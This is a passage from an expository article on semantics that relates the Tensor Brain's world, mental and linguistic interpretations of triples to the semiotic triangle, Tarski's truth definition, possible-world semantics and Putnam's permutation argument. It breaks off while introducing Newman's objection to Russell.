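# How an agent's internal symbols relate to the world: truth-conditional, mental and linguistic semantics

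## What are the three kinds of meaning a symbol can have?

Semantics is the study of meaning, or how words, sentences and other symbols relate to what they stand for. Philosophers, linguists, psychologists and computer scientists all study it, but they disagree about where to look for meaning. Some look in the outside world, some in the mind of whoever uses the symbol, and some in the language that speakers share.

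An example shows how the three kinds of meaning differ. Computer scientists often write simple facts as triples of the form (subject, predicate, object). Suppose an agent (a person, animal or machine that perceives and acts) has the triple (Sparky, ownedBy, Jack) in memory, where Sparky is a dog and Jack is a man. Whether the triple is true depends on events such as a sale or a gift, not on the agent's opinion. In the agent's head, the triple is presumably some stored knowledge that leads the agent to expect Jack nearby when Sparky is waiting outside a shop. A listener who knows English and the two names can work out what the sentence "Jack owns Sparky" means without knowing whether it is true or whether the speaker believes it.

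The example comes from research on a model of the brain. Tresp, Sharifzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *The Tensor Brain*, propose a computational account of how an agent perceives and remembers, in which both activities produce triples. Taking their cue from a 1923 diagram by C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards that links word, thought and thing, they look at triples from three perspectives:

- World semantics, also called truth-conditional semantics, concerns the world as it is independently of the agent. (Munich, partOf, Bavaria) has a clear interpretation there, and so has (Sparky, looksAt, Jack).
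- Mental semantics, which Tresp and colleagues call neurocognitive, concerns the triple as a statement made of concepts in an agent's mind. Such a statement may have a plain meaning in the world, but it may also be untestable. Their example is (Love, strongerThan, Hate). It is hard to say what observation would settle it, yet a person can believe it and live by it.
- Linguistic semantics concerns the triple as a simple clause that the agent utters. Real speech is more elaborate, because intent, social context and cultural background all shape it.

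Tresp and colleagues take the agent's perspective and model personal Bayesian probabilities, which are one agent's degrees of belief. They consider only statements that can be true or false in that agent's mind, such as (Sparky, ownedBy, Jack), and facts that bear on observation, such as (Sparky, hasColor, Black). They describe this restriction as practical rather than principled.

The article says very little about how the three perspectives connect. It suggests that thought and reality agree on some matters simply because the agent has to act correctly and survive. On other matters, agents probably disagree with one another, and personal emotion may help decide what an agent counts as true. The article calls the relation between statements in the mind and statements in language an open debate and leaves a fuller discussion out of scope. That seems fair in a paper about memory, but it leaves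 the three perspectives without a theory that connects them.

### Where the three come apart

In the simplest case, Jack owns Sparky, the agent believes that he does, and the agent reports it in the right words. The need for three kinds of semantics becomes obvious only when one of these is not true.

| Case | The world | The agent's mind | The sentence in shared English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack has sold Sparky to Mary, and the agent has not heard | Mary owns Sparky | The agent believes that Jack owns Sparky | "Jack owns Sparky": false, but sincere |
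| The agent knows of the sale and lies | Mary owns Sparky | The agent believes that Mary owns Sparky | "Jack owns Sparky": false and insincere |
| There was no sale, and the agent thinks "fosters" is another word for "owns" | Jack owns Sparky | The agent believes that Jack owns Sparky | "Jack fosters Sparky": false, because "fosters" means temporary care |

The mistaken agent and the liar utter the same false sentence in the same world and differ only in what they believe, so a listener can't tell them apart by checking the sale papers or a dictionary. The agent who misuses "fosters" has a true belief but utters a false sentence, with no wish to deceive anyone. More generally, Baggio (2025) states in *Meaning* that what a speaker intends can differ from both the conventional meaning of the words and the hearer's interpretation.

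Ownership suits the example because it isn't visible. *How the (Tensor-) Brain uses Embeddings and Embodiment to Encode Senses* (Tresp and Li, 2024) shows the model's output for a picture of a dog and a bench. The model labels the dog Sparky and produces statements about the scene, such as (Dog, sit on, Bench). It also produces (Sparky, ownedBy, Jack), although Jack isn't in the picture. That triple comes from stored background knowledge, so it can go out of date and nothing in the picture would correct it.

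The notation in *The Tensor Brain* makes it easy to confuse what an agent believes with what is true. For each triple at each moment, Tresp and colleagues define a variable Y with subscripts s, p, o and t, for subject, predicate, object and time. Y equals 1 if the agent is certain that the triple is true at t, and 0 if the agent has observed it to be false. Some triples, such as (Munich, partOf, Bavaria), keep the value 1 throughout the agent's life, while the value of (Munich, weather, Sunny) changes from day to day. These values represent what the agent takes to be true. If Jack sells his dog Sparky on Monday and the agent remains certain that he owns the dog, Monday's value is 1 even though Jack no longer owns Sparky.

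### Words for talking about meaning

A *symbol* is a discrete item, in a language or inside an agent, that stands for something. Usage varies even within one research group. When Tresp and colleagues contrast thought with speech, they place concepts in the mind and symbols in language, but Tresp and Li also use "symbol" for the labels inside the brain. The wider use is more convenient, as long as one distinguishes the word from the *concept*, the mental item an agent uses to sort and think about things. A French speaker says "chien" where an English speaker says "dog", but the two may well have much the same concept. The *referent* is whatever in the world a symbol or thought picks out, which for "Sparky" is one particular animal.

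A *proposition* is what a sentence expresses and what a person believes or doubts. "Jack owns Sparky" and "Sparky belongs to Jack" express the same proposition. A proposition's *truth condition* is how the world has to be for it to be true, and one can know the truth condition without knowing whether the proposition is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) uses sentences about belief to argue that truth values can't replace propositions. Suppose "Jack owns Sparky" and "Munich is in Bavaria" are both true. Mary can still believe one and have no opinion on the other, so what she believes must be more specific than a truth value.

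Some triples can express more than one proposition. (Sparky, hasColor, Black) is clear enough, but Tresp and colleagues point out that (Dog, hasColor, Black) could mean that at least one dog is black, that some or most dogs are, or that all are. They choose to interpret it in terms of frequencies, though the triple itself does not require this.

A representation's *content* is what it means, and its *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that carries that meaning. Ink on a page, a sound wave and a pattern of firing neurons are different vehicles that can all carry the content that Jack owns Sparky. Vehicles have properties that contents lack, such as the loudness of a sound.

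Most discussion concerns this informative kind of content. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* adds that most theorists also recognise imperative content, the kind a command has. "Fetch Sparky" can be obeyed or ignored but is neither true nor false, so truth-conditional semantics fits it badly.

Philosophers widely use the distinction between content and vehicle but still argue over the status of each. Frances Egan's 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation* treats vehicles as real and takes a pragmatic view of content, denying that any substantive relation ties a mental state to what it represents. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call these two positions "uneasy bedfellows".

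*Grounding* connects a symbol to what it stands for without relying on other symbols. An agent might store (Sparky, type, Dog) and (Dog, subClass, Mammal), but however many triples it adds, they only link symbols to more symbols. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Di Donato (2009), in *Geospatial semantics*, illustrates it with a pocket calculator, where 2+2=4 means something to the person who types it but not to the calculator.

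The Tensor Brain is a *neural network*, a program made of many simple connected units, in which each connection has a numerical weight that training adjusts. A unit adds up the weighted signals that reach it and passes on a number, its *activation*. In Tresp and Li's formula, a unit with total input q has the activation 1/(1 + e^(−q)), which lies between 0 and 1. An input of 0 gives 0.5, an input of 2 gives about 0.88, and an input of −2 gives about 0.12. An *embedding* is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a symbol inside a network. In the Tensor Brain, Sparky's embedding is the list of weights on the connections between the label for Sparky and a layer of units that all the labels share. A *language model* is a neural network that computes, from a stretch of text, the probability of each possible next word or word-piece. Its developers set its weights by training it on large amounts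 of text, and every word or word-piece in its vocabulary has an embedding.

### What a symbol means, and what makes it mean that

People often confuse the question of what a symbol means with the question of what makes it mean that. In *General Semantics* (1970), the philosopher David Lewis wrote that "only confusion comes of mixing" two topics: the description of a language as an abstract system that pairs symbols with aspects of the world, and the description of the psychological and social facts that make it the language of a given population.

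The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the two kinds of theory semantic and metasemantic, and compares them to two ways an anthropologist can study table manners. A semantic theory is like a record of which actions a community considers rude, and a metasemantic theory is like an explanation of how the community came to have those manners rather than others. A complete list of rude actions would not provide that explanation. But the two inquiries constrain each other, because the explanation has to fit the manners the community actually has.

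The semantic answer is that "Sparky" in the agent's triple stands for Jack's dog. The metasemantic question, why it stands for that dog, has several candidate answers. Perhaps it does so because the agent learned the symbol in the dog's presence, because the neighbours use the name for him, or because the sight of him reliably activates it. In ordinary life, all three explanations pick out the same animal. They pick out different animals if the agent learned the name from Jack's dog but has since mostly seen a lookalike that lives across the road and mistaken it for him.

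The same two questions arise for mental states. In *Naturalising Representational Content*, Shea describes the project as explaining what makes something a representation at all and which facts give it the content it has. Such an explanation is called a theory of content.

The "mind and brain" heading in Tresp and colleagues' list seems to mix content with vehicle. They describe a triple as a statement based on concepts in the agent's mind, which concerns content. They also hypothesise that it corresponds to a sequence of index representations (the brain's labels) firing one after another, which concerns the vehicle. The hypothesis could be correct in every detail without explaining why one of those firings is about Sparky and not about the lookalike.

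Verificationism holds that a sentence has meaning only if experience could in some way verify or refute it. This is a test for whether a sentence has any meaning at all, so it answers neither question. A strict verificationist would presumably reject (Love, strongerThan, Hate) as meaningless, but Tresp and colleagues accept it as a statement in the agent's mind, even though its interpretation in the world is unclear.

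### Other ways to divide semantics

*Meanings as Conceptual Structures* (Gärdenfors, 1995) divides semantics into two kinds, realist and cognitive, instead of three. Realist semantics places meanings in the world. Its extensional version maps names to objects and predicates to sets of objects, which makes sentences true or false. Its intensional version does the same across many possible worlds and identifies a proposition with the set of worlds in which it is true. In both versions, an expression's meaning does not depend on how any individual user understands it. Cognitive semantics instead maps expressions to mental structures. Gärdenfors writes that "meaning comes before truth" in this view, because truth is determined only later, when someone compares those structures with the world.

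So Gärdenfors treats the world and the mind as rival answers to what a meaning is, whereas Tresp and colleagues treat them as two views of one triple. Gärdenfors also counts language as part of the cognitive structure, not as something independent of it. That makes it awkward to describe the error of the agent who misuses "fosters", because the error is a mismatch between one speaker's mental structure and everyone else's English.

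Each of his two camps favours different examples. Baggio, who draws a similar line between model-theoretic and cognitive approaches, gives an example for each. "Engines emit CO2" is true if "engines" refers to fossil-fuel motors and false if it refers to electric ones, which a theory that maps words to sets explains well. "Time is a thief" attributes to time some of what people associate with thieves, such as stealth and the loss of something valuable, rather than placing time in the set of thieves. A theory of relations between concepts explains this much better.

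Cognitive research also has a fourfold division into logical, linguistic, psychological and cognitive semantics. Logical semantics corresponds roughly to world semantics. It treats meaning as a relation between a symbol and the object it denotes, and it explains much about whole sentences, such as how "all" and "some" work, but rather little about the meanings of individual words. The fourfold scheme separates psychological from cognitive semantics, while the three-way split groups everything in the agent's head together.

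Some theories combine features of mental and world semantics. Tresp and colleagues cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor under world semantics, even though he held that people think in an inner language, often called Mentalese. This is probably because Fodor's symbols are in the head but, according to Gärdenfors, their meaning still consists in reference to external things and in truth conditions. A symbol can therefore be in the mind and still have a meaning that depends on the world, and (Sparky, ownedBy, Jack) in the agent's memory may well be such a symbol.

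## What is the semiotic triangle, and what does it leave open?

The semiotic triangle is a diagram that connects a word, the thought behind it and the thing the word stands for. The best-known version is in Ogden and Richards's *The Meaning of Meaning* (1923), which blames much of the confusion in philosophy on the superstition that words are somehow parts of things or always have things corresponding to them.

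The *symbol*, at the lower left of the triangle, is a word, sentence or other sign. The *thought or reference*, at the top, is the mental act of thinking of something. (Philosophers now mostly use "reference" for the relation between a word and a thing.) The *referent*, at the lower right, is whatever the person is thinking of. Ogden and Richards chose "referent" over "thing" because ordinary speakers reserve "thing" for material objects, and people can also think about something like a war.

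The left side of the triangle is a causal relation between symbol and thought. Suppose Jack tells Mary, "Sparky is at the gate." Jack's thought of the dog helps cause his words, as do his purpose, his attitude and the effect he hopes to have on Mary. The words then cause Mary to think of Sparky and to take up an attitude more or less like Jack's.

The right side joins thought and referent. This relation is fairly direct if Jack is looking at the dog. It is very indirect if he is thinking of Napoleon, since a chain of historians, records and eyewitnesses lies between his thought and the man.

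The base of the triangle, between symbol and referent, is a dotted line. Ogden and Richards write that there is "no relevant relation other than the indirect one", which consists in somebody's using the symbol to stand for the referent. They call this relation "imputed" and the other two real. "Sparky" stands for Sparky only because people think of the dog and use the word accordingly. People say that the word refers to the dog in the same way that they say a gardener mows the lawn, although the mower does the cutting. Drawings, gestures and words like "cuckoo" are exceptions, because they resemble their referents and so have a direct relation to them.

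The triangle also separates incorrect statements from false ones. A symbol is correct if it causes a suitable hearer to have a thought similar to the speaker's, and it is true if it "correctly records an adequate reference". The book's example is a speaker who says that Charles I died in his bed, making witty remarks. The speaker is probably thinking of Charles II, so the thought is sound but the name is wrong. The agent who takes "fosters" to be another word for "owns" makes the same kind of mistake. For Ogden and Richards, that agent's "Jack fosters Sparky" is incorrect rather than false. In truth-conditional semantics it is false, because its truth depends on what the words mean in English. The book says little about lying, since most of it is about honest communication.

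### How a thought comes to be about something

If the two upper sides are causal, a theory of meaning has to explain how causes make a mental event a thought of one thing and not another. Ogden and Richards use the *engram*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Semon's term for the trace that an experience leaves in an organism. McElvenny (2014) notes in *Ogden and Richards' The Meaning of Meaning and early analytic philosophy* that they used the word somewhat ironically, because they thought it was a new name for familiar ideas about association.

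Their main example is striking a match. A person who has struck many matches has heard a scrape and then seen a flame each time, and these experiences leave an engram of the whole sequence. The next scrape resembles one part of the sequence, which is enough to excite the engram and make the person expect a flame, so the scrape has become a sign. In another example, a chicken seizes a yellow-and-black caterpillar, finds that it tastes foul and then avoids similar caterpillars. Words work the same way. Someone who often hears "Sparky" when the dog is there will come to think of him on hearing the name alone.

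On their account, the expectation is an expectation of flame because it resembles earlier thoughts that flames caused. "Directed to" flame means no more than "similar to what has been caused by" flame, so the thought does not have to look like a flame.

They explain truth in terms of a *context*, which is a group of related things or events of a kind that recurs almost uniformly. A scrape and the flame that follows it form an external context. The person's expectation and past experiences of scrapes and flames form a psychological context. The expectation's referent is the event, if any, that completes the external context begun by the present scrape. If the match lights, the expectation is true and the flame is its referent. If the match is damp, no event completes the context and the expectation is false. A false thought therefore has no referent, strictly speaking, although they later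 extend the term to cover false beliefs for convenience.

None of this requires mental images. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who also drew on Semon, gave images a large role in his 1921 theory. Ogden and Richards doubted that everyone has them and thought them mostly unnecessary, since a hungry person's mouth waters without any image of a taste.

### Older triangles and two rivals

The view that words refer to things through the mind goes back to Aristotle's *De Interpretatione*. *Aristotle and Augustine* (Daylight, 2017) quotes a translation in which spoken sounds are symbols of "affections in the soul" and written marks are symbols of spoken sounds. For Aristotle, words are conventional but thoughts are not, because sounds and marks differ from one people to another, while the affections are the same for everyone, as are the actual things they are likenesses of.

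The weak point is the claim that thoughts are likenesses of things. Daylight repeats Norman Kretzmann's objection that two likenesses of one thing need not be like each other, so people who share a world may not share thoughts. It is also hard to see what the thought that a cat will soon wake could be a likeness of, as the translator J. L. Ackrill complained. The engram theory avoids both difficulties, because an effect need not resemble its cause.

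The Stoics put the *lekton*, or "sayable", in the middle instead of Aristotle's affection, which happens in somebody's soul. A lekton is what a speaker can put into words. According to Sluiter (1997), in *The Greek Tradition*, it is an incorporeal meaning that mediates between the corporeal word-form and the referent.

Aristotle's version lasted longer. According to Allan's *A history of semantics*, Boethius, who died in 524, was a major influence in carrying it into medieval Latin philosophy. The scholastics summed it up in the formula *vox significat mediantibus conceptibus*, "the word signifies through the medium of concepts". Peter Abelard disagreed, holding that sentences are about the world and not about anyone's understanding of it. In his *Essay* of 1690, John Locke denied any natural tie between a word and a thing, and held that words represent ideas of things rather than the things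 themselves.

The triangular diagram was not new either, as the Austrian philosopher Heinrich Gomperz had published triangles with similar labels in 1908. He distinguished the sounds of a statement, its import or sense, and its foundation, the piece of reality it concerns. One foundation can support several statements. For example, "This bird is flying" and "This is a bird" may concern the same starling. Ogden and Richards summarise his theory in an appendix, but they relied on another author's account and, as McElvenny observes, do not mention his diagrams. Richards later told Ogden that he had not known the scholastic formula either.

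The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce also used three terms: the sign, its *object* and its *interpretant*, which is the effect the sign produces in whoever interprets it. The effect may be a feeling, an effort or a further sign. The interpretant is therefore closer to Mary's thought on hearing Jack than to Jack's thought before he speaks. Peirce also divided the object, which has only one corner in the triangle, into two. The immediate object is the object as the sign represents it, and the dynamical object is the reality itself. If Jack has sold Sparky to Mary, the phrase "Jack's dog Sparky" still presents the dog as Jack's, although it now belongs to Mary.

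The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure described the sign as having two parts, a concept and an "acoustic image" (the mental impression of a sound), with no referent. Ogden and Richards complained that this cut his theory off from scientific verification. The complaint is fair if the theory is supposed to explain how anyone could check whether Jack owns Sparky. But Saussure was studying a language as a system, in which a word's value depends on how it contrasts with related words. Part of what "fosters" means in English comes from its contrast with "owns" and "adopts", and one can study that contrast without examining the things the words refer to.

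| | Word | Middle term | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Spoken sound | Affection of the soul | Actual thing |
| Stoics | Word-form | Sayable | Referent |
| Locke | Word | Idea | Thing |
| Peirce | Sign | Interpretant | Object |
| Gomperz | Sounds | Import | Foundation |
| Saussure | Acoustic image | Concept | None |
| Ogden and Richards | Symbol | Thought or reference | Referent |

### Is the top corner private?

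The German logician Gottlob Frege would have objected to putting a thought, in the sense of a mental event, at the top of the triangle. In 1892 he distinguished an expression's *sense* from its *reference*, the object it picks out. "The evening star" and "the morning star" both refer to Venus, but they differ in sense because they present the planet in different ways. Frege also recognised a third item, the subjective idea that accompanies a name in one person's mind. The sense is neither subjective nor the object itself.

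This matters whenever people disagree. Suppose Jack says that Sparky is ill and Mary doubts it. If each has only a private idea, Mary is not doubting the same thing that Jack asserts. On Frege's account she is, because both grasp the same sense.

Ogden and Richards could reply that the two thoughts are similar and concern the same dog, which is enough for a disagreement. The planet example is harder, because a person can believe that the evening star is visible tonight and doubt that the morning star is, though the referent is the same. They could say that evening and morning sightings leave different engrams, so the person has two thoughts. That seems a good answer for one person. But engrams come from individual history, and no two people have the same history, so the engram theory has many thoughts that are more or less alike instead of Frege's one sense that everybody can grasp.

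The remaining question is whether people who share a meaning must grasp exactly the same meaning or only similar ones. Frege's view that it must be the same looks stronger for logic and mathematics, where the validity of a proof can't depend on how closely two readers' memories match. Similarity is probably enough for most conversation. Frege's view also leaves it unclear how a brain could grasp a sense, which on his view is neither a mental event nor a physical object.

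The worry about privacy is more acute in Locke's version because he counted colours and tastes as subjective. If "sweet" stands for an idea in the speaker's mind, a hearer can't compare that idea with her own, and two people could apply the word to the same foods all their lives while having different ideas. Ogden and Richards largely accept this. "We ought to regard communication as a difficult matter," they write, and they consider a close match between different people's thoughts comparatively rare. Their remedy is to define a word by starting from things both people can point to or experience and moving by agreed steps to the referent. This can give two people a common referent, which is enough for buying sugar, but it can't show that their thoughts are alike.

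### Words with no obvious referent

"Unicorn", "and" and "seven" are all meaningful, but it is hard to say what referent belongs at the triangle's lower right corner for any of them. Aristotle's example of the "goat-stag" raised the same problem.

Ogden and Richards have a reasonable answer for "unicorn". They hold that every compound thought consists of simpler ones, so a thought of a unicorn could be built from thoughts of horses and horns, which do have referents. They treat Hamlet similarly, as fictitious in the sense that Shakespeare's thought had no single referent.

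The word "and" needs different treatment. Ogden and Richards regard words like "or", "if" and "not" as part of the machinery of language, and they mock logicians who look for entities that such words name. In their theory, the form "p and q" should correspond to some way of interweaving contexts, but they admit that the details are still conjectural. If they are right, the triangle fits names and whole statements and was never meant to fit each word separately. This concession is sensible, but it leaves a large part of any language unexplained.

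"Seven" is the hardest case. Ogden and Richards reject universals, the supposed general entities behind words such as "property" and "relation", and allow such words to stand only, and indirectly, for individual things. "Seven" would then presumably stand for groups of seven things. But "seven is prime" doesn't seem to be about any particular group, and it would presumably be true even if nobody had ever met seven of anything. The philosopher Edmund Husserl argued that ideal objects must exist, whether or not anyone thinks of them, because statements such as "four is an even number" are true. If so, "seven" could refer to an ideal object, but that object couldn't leave an engram.

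### What the sides do not explain

Labelling a line "causal" does not explain much by itself. When Jack thinks of Sparky, the causes include the dog, the light, Jack's eyes and perhaps the bark that made him look up, but the thought is only about the dog. The engram theory is supposed to single out the right cause, so the objection that the diagram merely names its relations is unfair to the book as a whole. But the theory has trouble with the agent who learned the name "Sparky" for Jack's dog and has since mostly seen a lookalike.

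The agent's present thought resembles earlier thoughts caused by Sparky and earlier thoughts caused by the lookalike. Which animal it is about depends on which features define the recurring context. If the feature is "small black dog", both animals qualify. If it is "Jack's dog", only Sparky does, but nothing in the trace seems to select that feature. Ogden and Richards saw a general version of this difficulty: contexts defined by very general features, such as one event following another, are perfectly uniform but uninformative, while those defined by very specific features do not recur. They therefore speak of probabilities, so that a scrape is probably followed by a flame. Frequency does not help here because it would favour the lookalike. Russell, who reviewed the book, found its account of how thoughts direct attention too indefinite, and later theories of content are attempts to supply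 what is missing.

Russell's work also suggests a doubt about whether the top corner is always occupied. He thought that when someone shouts a warning about a car and the hearer jumps, the words could act directly, without any image in between. Ogden and Richards can answer that the words excited an engram, and that a thought in their sense need not be an image. But then a thought requires very little. The chicken's refusal of the caterpillar involves a thought in much the same sense as Jack's opinion about who owns his dog, and the diagram does not distinguish them.

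### Three corners and three interpretations

The three-way split that Tresp and colleagues introduced in 2021 interprets a single statement, such as (Sparky, ownedBy, Jack), separately in the world, in the agent's mind and in language. The semiotic triangle instead describes one relation with three terms, in which somebody uses a symbol, by way of a thought, to stand for a referent.

The triple (Love, strongerThan, Hate) illustrates the difference. In the triangle, it is unclear what to put at the referent corner, and the relation is incomplete without a referent. In the split, this problem affects only one of the three interpretations.

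The shared language is also easier to place in the split, which gives it an interpretation of its own. The triangle has no corner for English itself. Ogden and Richards rule that a symbol refers to what someone actually uses it to refer to, even if good usage requires something else. By that rule, the agent's "fosters" refers to owning.

But unlike the split, the triangle at least proposes how a word, a thought and a dog come to be connected, through causes that run from the dog to the thought and from the thought to the word. Giving all three interpretations of (Sparky, ownedBy, Jack) in full would still not explain why the statement in the agent's mind concerns the same dog as the claim about the world.

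## What makes a statement true of the world?

Truth-conditional semantics explains what a sentence means by stating the conditions under which it is true. It assigns things in the world to names and predicates, then gives rules that determine the truth value of every sentence from those assignments.

In the 1960s some linguists explained the meaning of a sentence by translating it into an artificial vocabulary of "semantic markers", such as (Human) and (Male). In *General Semantics*, Lewis objected that this only replaces one set of symbols with another, which he called Markerese. A person could know the Markerese translation of an English sentence without knowing when the sentence is true, and a translation into Latin might serve as well. "Semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics," he wrote. His objection also applies to triples. Rewriting "Jack owns Sparky" as (Sparky,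 ownedBy, Jack) gives a neater notation but does not connect the name "Sparky" to a dog.

### Tarski's definition of truth

Most of the tools for answering this question come from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who lectured on truth in 1930 and published a monograph on it in 1933 (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Semantic Theory of Truth*). *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (Tarski, 1944) explains the main ideas informally. Tarski applied "true" to the sentences of one language at a time, because a sentence that is true in one language can be false or meaningless in another.

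He began with a test for any definition of truth. For every sentence of the language, the definition has to imply a statement like this one:

"Jack owns Sparky" is true if, and only if, Jack owns Sparky.

In "'Jack owns Sparky' is true if, and only if, Jack owns Sparky", the left side mentions the sentence, and the right side uses it to make a claim about a man and a dog. The statement looks trivial only because both sides are in English. An English speaker could learn something about German from "'Sparky gehört Jack' is true if, and only if, Jack owns Sparky". Tarski required a definition of truth to imply every statement of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* notes that he called this test Convention T. Each such statement covers a single sentence, and a language can have infinitely many sentences, so nobody could define truth by listing the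 statements.

One obstacle is the liar paradox. By Tarski's test, the sentence "This sentence is not true" would be true if and only if it is not true. Tarski attributed the paradox to languages that contain names for their own sentences and a word "true" that applies to those sentences. He therefore defined truth for one language, the *object language*, in a separate and richer one, the *metalanguage*. In the German example, German is the object language and English is the metalanguage.

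The other obstacle is that longer sentences don't always consist of shorter ones. "Jack owns every dog" combines "x is a dog" with "Jack owns x", and neither is true or false until "x" stands for something. Tarski therefore first defined a relation he called *satisfaction*. Sparky satisfies "x is a dog", and Munich does not. Tarski specified which objects satisfy the simplest expressions, then gave a rule for each way of combining them. For example, an object satisfies an "or" expression if it satisfies at least one of its parts. A complete sentence has no "x" left to fill, so either every object satisfies it or none does. Tarski defined a true sentence as one that every object satisfies.

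### A world with three objects

A *model* consists of a collection of objects, called the domain, and an interpretation, which assigns something from the domain to each name and predicate. Suppose that the domain contains only a dog, a man and a woman, and that the interpretation is as follows:

- "Sparky" names the dog, "Jack" names the man and "Mary" names the woman.
- "Dog" applies to the members of the set {dog}.
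- "ownedBy" applies to the ordered pairs in the set {⟨dog, man⟩}, in which the owner comes second.

A triple is true if the pair of things its two names stand for is in the predicate's set. (Sparky, ownedBy, Jack) is true because its pair, ⟨dog, man⟩, is in the set for ownedBy. (Sparky, ownedBy, Mary) is false because its pair, ⟨dog, woman⟩, is not in that set.

"Jack owns every dog" is true if every object satisfies "if x is a dog, then Jack owns x". The dog satisfies this because it is in the set for "Dog" and ⟨dog, man⟩ is in the set for "ownedBy". The man and the woman satisfy it because they aren't dogs, and logicians count an "if" statement as true when its first part is false. All three objects satisfy it, so the sentence is true. It would be false if the domain also contained a dog that Jack didn't own.

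### From truth to meaning

Tarski took the meanings of sentences for granted and used them to define truth. In 1967 the American philosopher Donald Davidson proposed instead to take truth as already understood and use it to explain meaning. The lecture notes *Meaning and Truth Conditions* summarise his claim that a theory of truth for a language can provide a theory of meaning for it. One attraction of this approach is that it could explain how people who have learned a limited number of words can understand sentences they have never heard before. Tarski's rules show how this could work, because a short list of assignments and rules yields a truth condition for every sentence.

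"If, and only if" requires only that both sides have the same truth value. If Jack does own Sparky, then it is correct to say that "Jack owns Sparky" is true if, and only if, Munich is in Bavaria, but this doesn't explain what the sentence means. Davidson answered this problem by requiring a theory to get every sentence right using the same few rules. A theory that used Munich to interpret "Jack" or "owns" would soon be wrong about other sentences containing those words. This requirement excludes the crude cases, but it is less clear that it excludes every subtle one.

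Another answer uses possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, including the way they actually are. In a second world with the same three objects, Jack has sold the dog to Mary, so the set for "ownedBy" is {⟨dog, woman⟩}. (Sparky, ownedBy, Jack) is true in the first world and false in the second, but the sale doesn't affect whether Munich is in Bavaria. The two statements therefore have different truth conditions, even if both are in fact true.

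A sentence's *intension* is the function that gives its truth value in each world. In Lewis's version, the function takes eight items as input: a world, a time, a place, a speaker, an audience, any objects the speaker points at, the preceding discourse, and values for variables such as "x". The truth of "I own Sparky" depends on the speaker, for example, and the truth of "Today is Tuesday" depends on the time. All logical truths have the same intension, because they are true whatever the input, but it would be absurd to say that they all mean the same. Lewis therefore held that a sentence's meaning also includes its grammatical structure and the intensions of its parts.

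The American logician Richard Montague extended these methods to English around 1970. He saw no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians. For a fragment of English, he paired each rule of grammar with a rule of meaning. In the calculation above, no single part of the formula corresponds to "every dog". Montague gave the phrase its own meaning, a function that takes a predicate and returns "true" if the predicate applies to every dog.

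Some adjectives show why intensions are necessary. Lewis pointed out that there is no set of alleged things from which to pick out the alleged Communists. Even if the Communists and the Maoists were the same people, the alleged Communists and the alleged Maoists might be different people. "Alleged" therefore has to operate on the noun's intension, not on the set of people the noun applies to.

Tarski thought that truth could be defined exactly only for languages with an exactly specified structure, and that for spoken languages such as English the definition could only be approximate.

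### What fixes the interpretation?

In the three-object model, "Sparky" names the dog by stipulation. Tarski's definition similarly starts from a list of which objects satisfy the simplest expressions. In 1972 the philosopher Hartry Field complained that such a list does not explain what makes a name stand for its bearer.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that knowing which sentences are true can't settle which interpretation is right, because different interpretations can make the same sentences true. His permutation argument only requires rearranging the objects in the domain. For example, we can replace the dog with the man, the man with the woman and the woman with the dog, both in what the names stand for and in the sets assigned to the predicates.

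| | Original interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Sparky" | the dog | the man |
| "Jack" | the man | the woman |
| "Mary" | the woman | the dog |
| "Dog" | {dog} | {man} |
| "ownedBy" | {⟨dog, man⟩} | {⟨man, woman⟩} |
| (Sparky, ownedBy, Jack) | true | true |
| (Sparky, ownedBy, Mary) | false | false |
| "Jack owns every dog" | true | true |

The shuffled interpretation gives every name a new referent without changing the truth value of any sentence. (Sparky, ownedBy, Jack) stays true because it is now about the pair ⟨man, woman⟩, which is in the new set for "ownedBy". (Sparky, ownedBy, Mary) stays false because it is now about ⟨man, dog⟩, which is not in that set. "Jack owns every dog" also stays true, since "Dog" now applies only to the man, "Jack" refers to the woman, and ⟨man, woman⟩ is in the set.

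The same method works for any model. If I is the original interpretation and π is the shuffle, the new interpretation I* sets I*(a) = π(I(a)) for each name a, and I*(R) consists of the pairs ⟨π(x), π(y)⟩ for which ⟨x, y⟩ is in I(R). Since π never sends two objects to the same object, ⟨I(a), I(b)⟩ is in I(R) exactly when ⟨I*(a), I*(b)⟩ is in I*(R). Simple sentences therefore keep their truth values, and longer ones do too, because the rules for "if" and "every" depend only on what satisfies the simpler parts.

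Possible worlds don't settle what the words refer to, because the same shuffle works in each of them. In the world where Jack has sold the dog, the shuffle changes the set for "ownedBy" from {⟨dog, woman⟩} to {⟨man, dog⟩}, and (Sparky, ownedBy, Mary) is true under both interpretations. The shuffle therefore changes what the words refer to without changing the intension of any sentence. Davidson accepted this result and treated reference as a device for working out truth conditions. His view is harder to accept if we want to know which animal an agent's symbol stands for.

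Button, in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*, separately examines several arguments of this kind that Putnam made. The most alarming conclusion is that a suitable interpretation can make false statements true. Suppose Jack has sold Sparky to Mary, but an agent who hasn't heard still believes (Sparky, ownedBy, Jack). If we interpret the agent's symbol "Jack" as naming Mary and "Mary" as naming Jack, and adjust the other predicates to suit, the agent's belief is true. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, states the general principle that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory. The exceptions are theories that contradict themselves and worlds with too few things in them. If the correct interpretation is whichever one makes an agent's total theory true, the agent can hardly ever be mistaken.

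Lewis called this conclusion incredible and took it as proof that something else must constrain reference. Putnam didn't believe that reference was so indeterminate either. PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument* explains that he was trying to show that a certain kind of realism leads to absurdity, the view that even an ideal theory, one that passed every possible test, might be false.

### Newman's objection to Russell

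Lewis credits an earlier version of the argument to the mathematician Max Newman, who used it against Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). Russell held that people know only the structure of the world beyond their perceptions. For example, someone who hears notes of different pitches can infer that the stimuli form a series in some respect, but not what that respect is.

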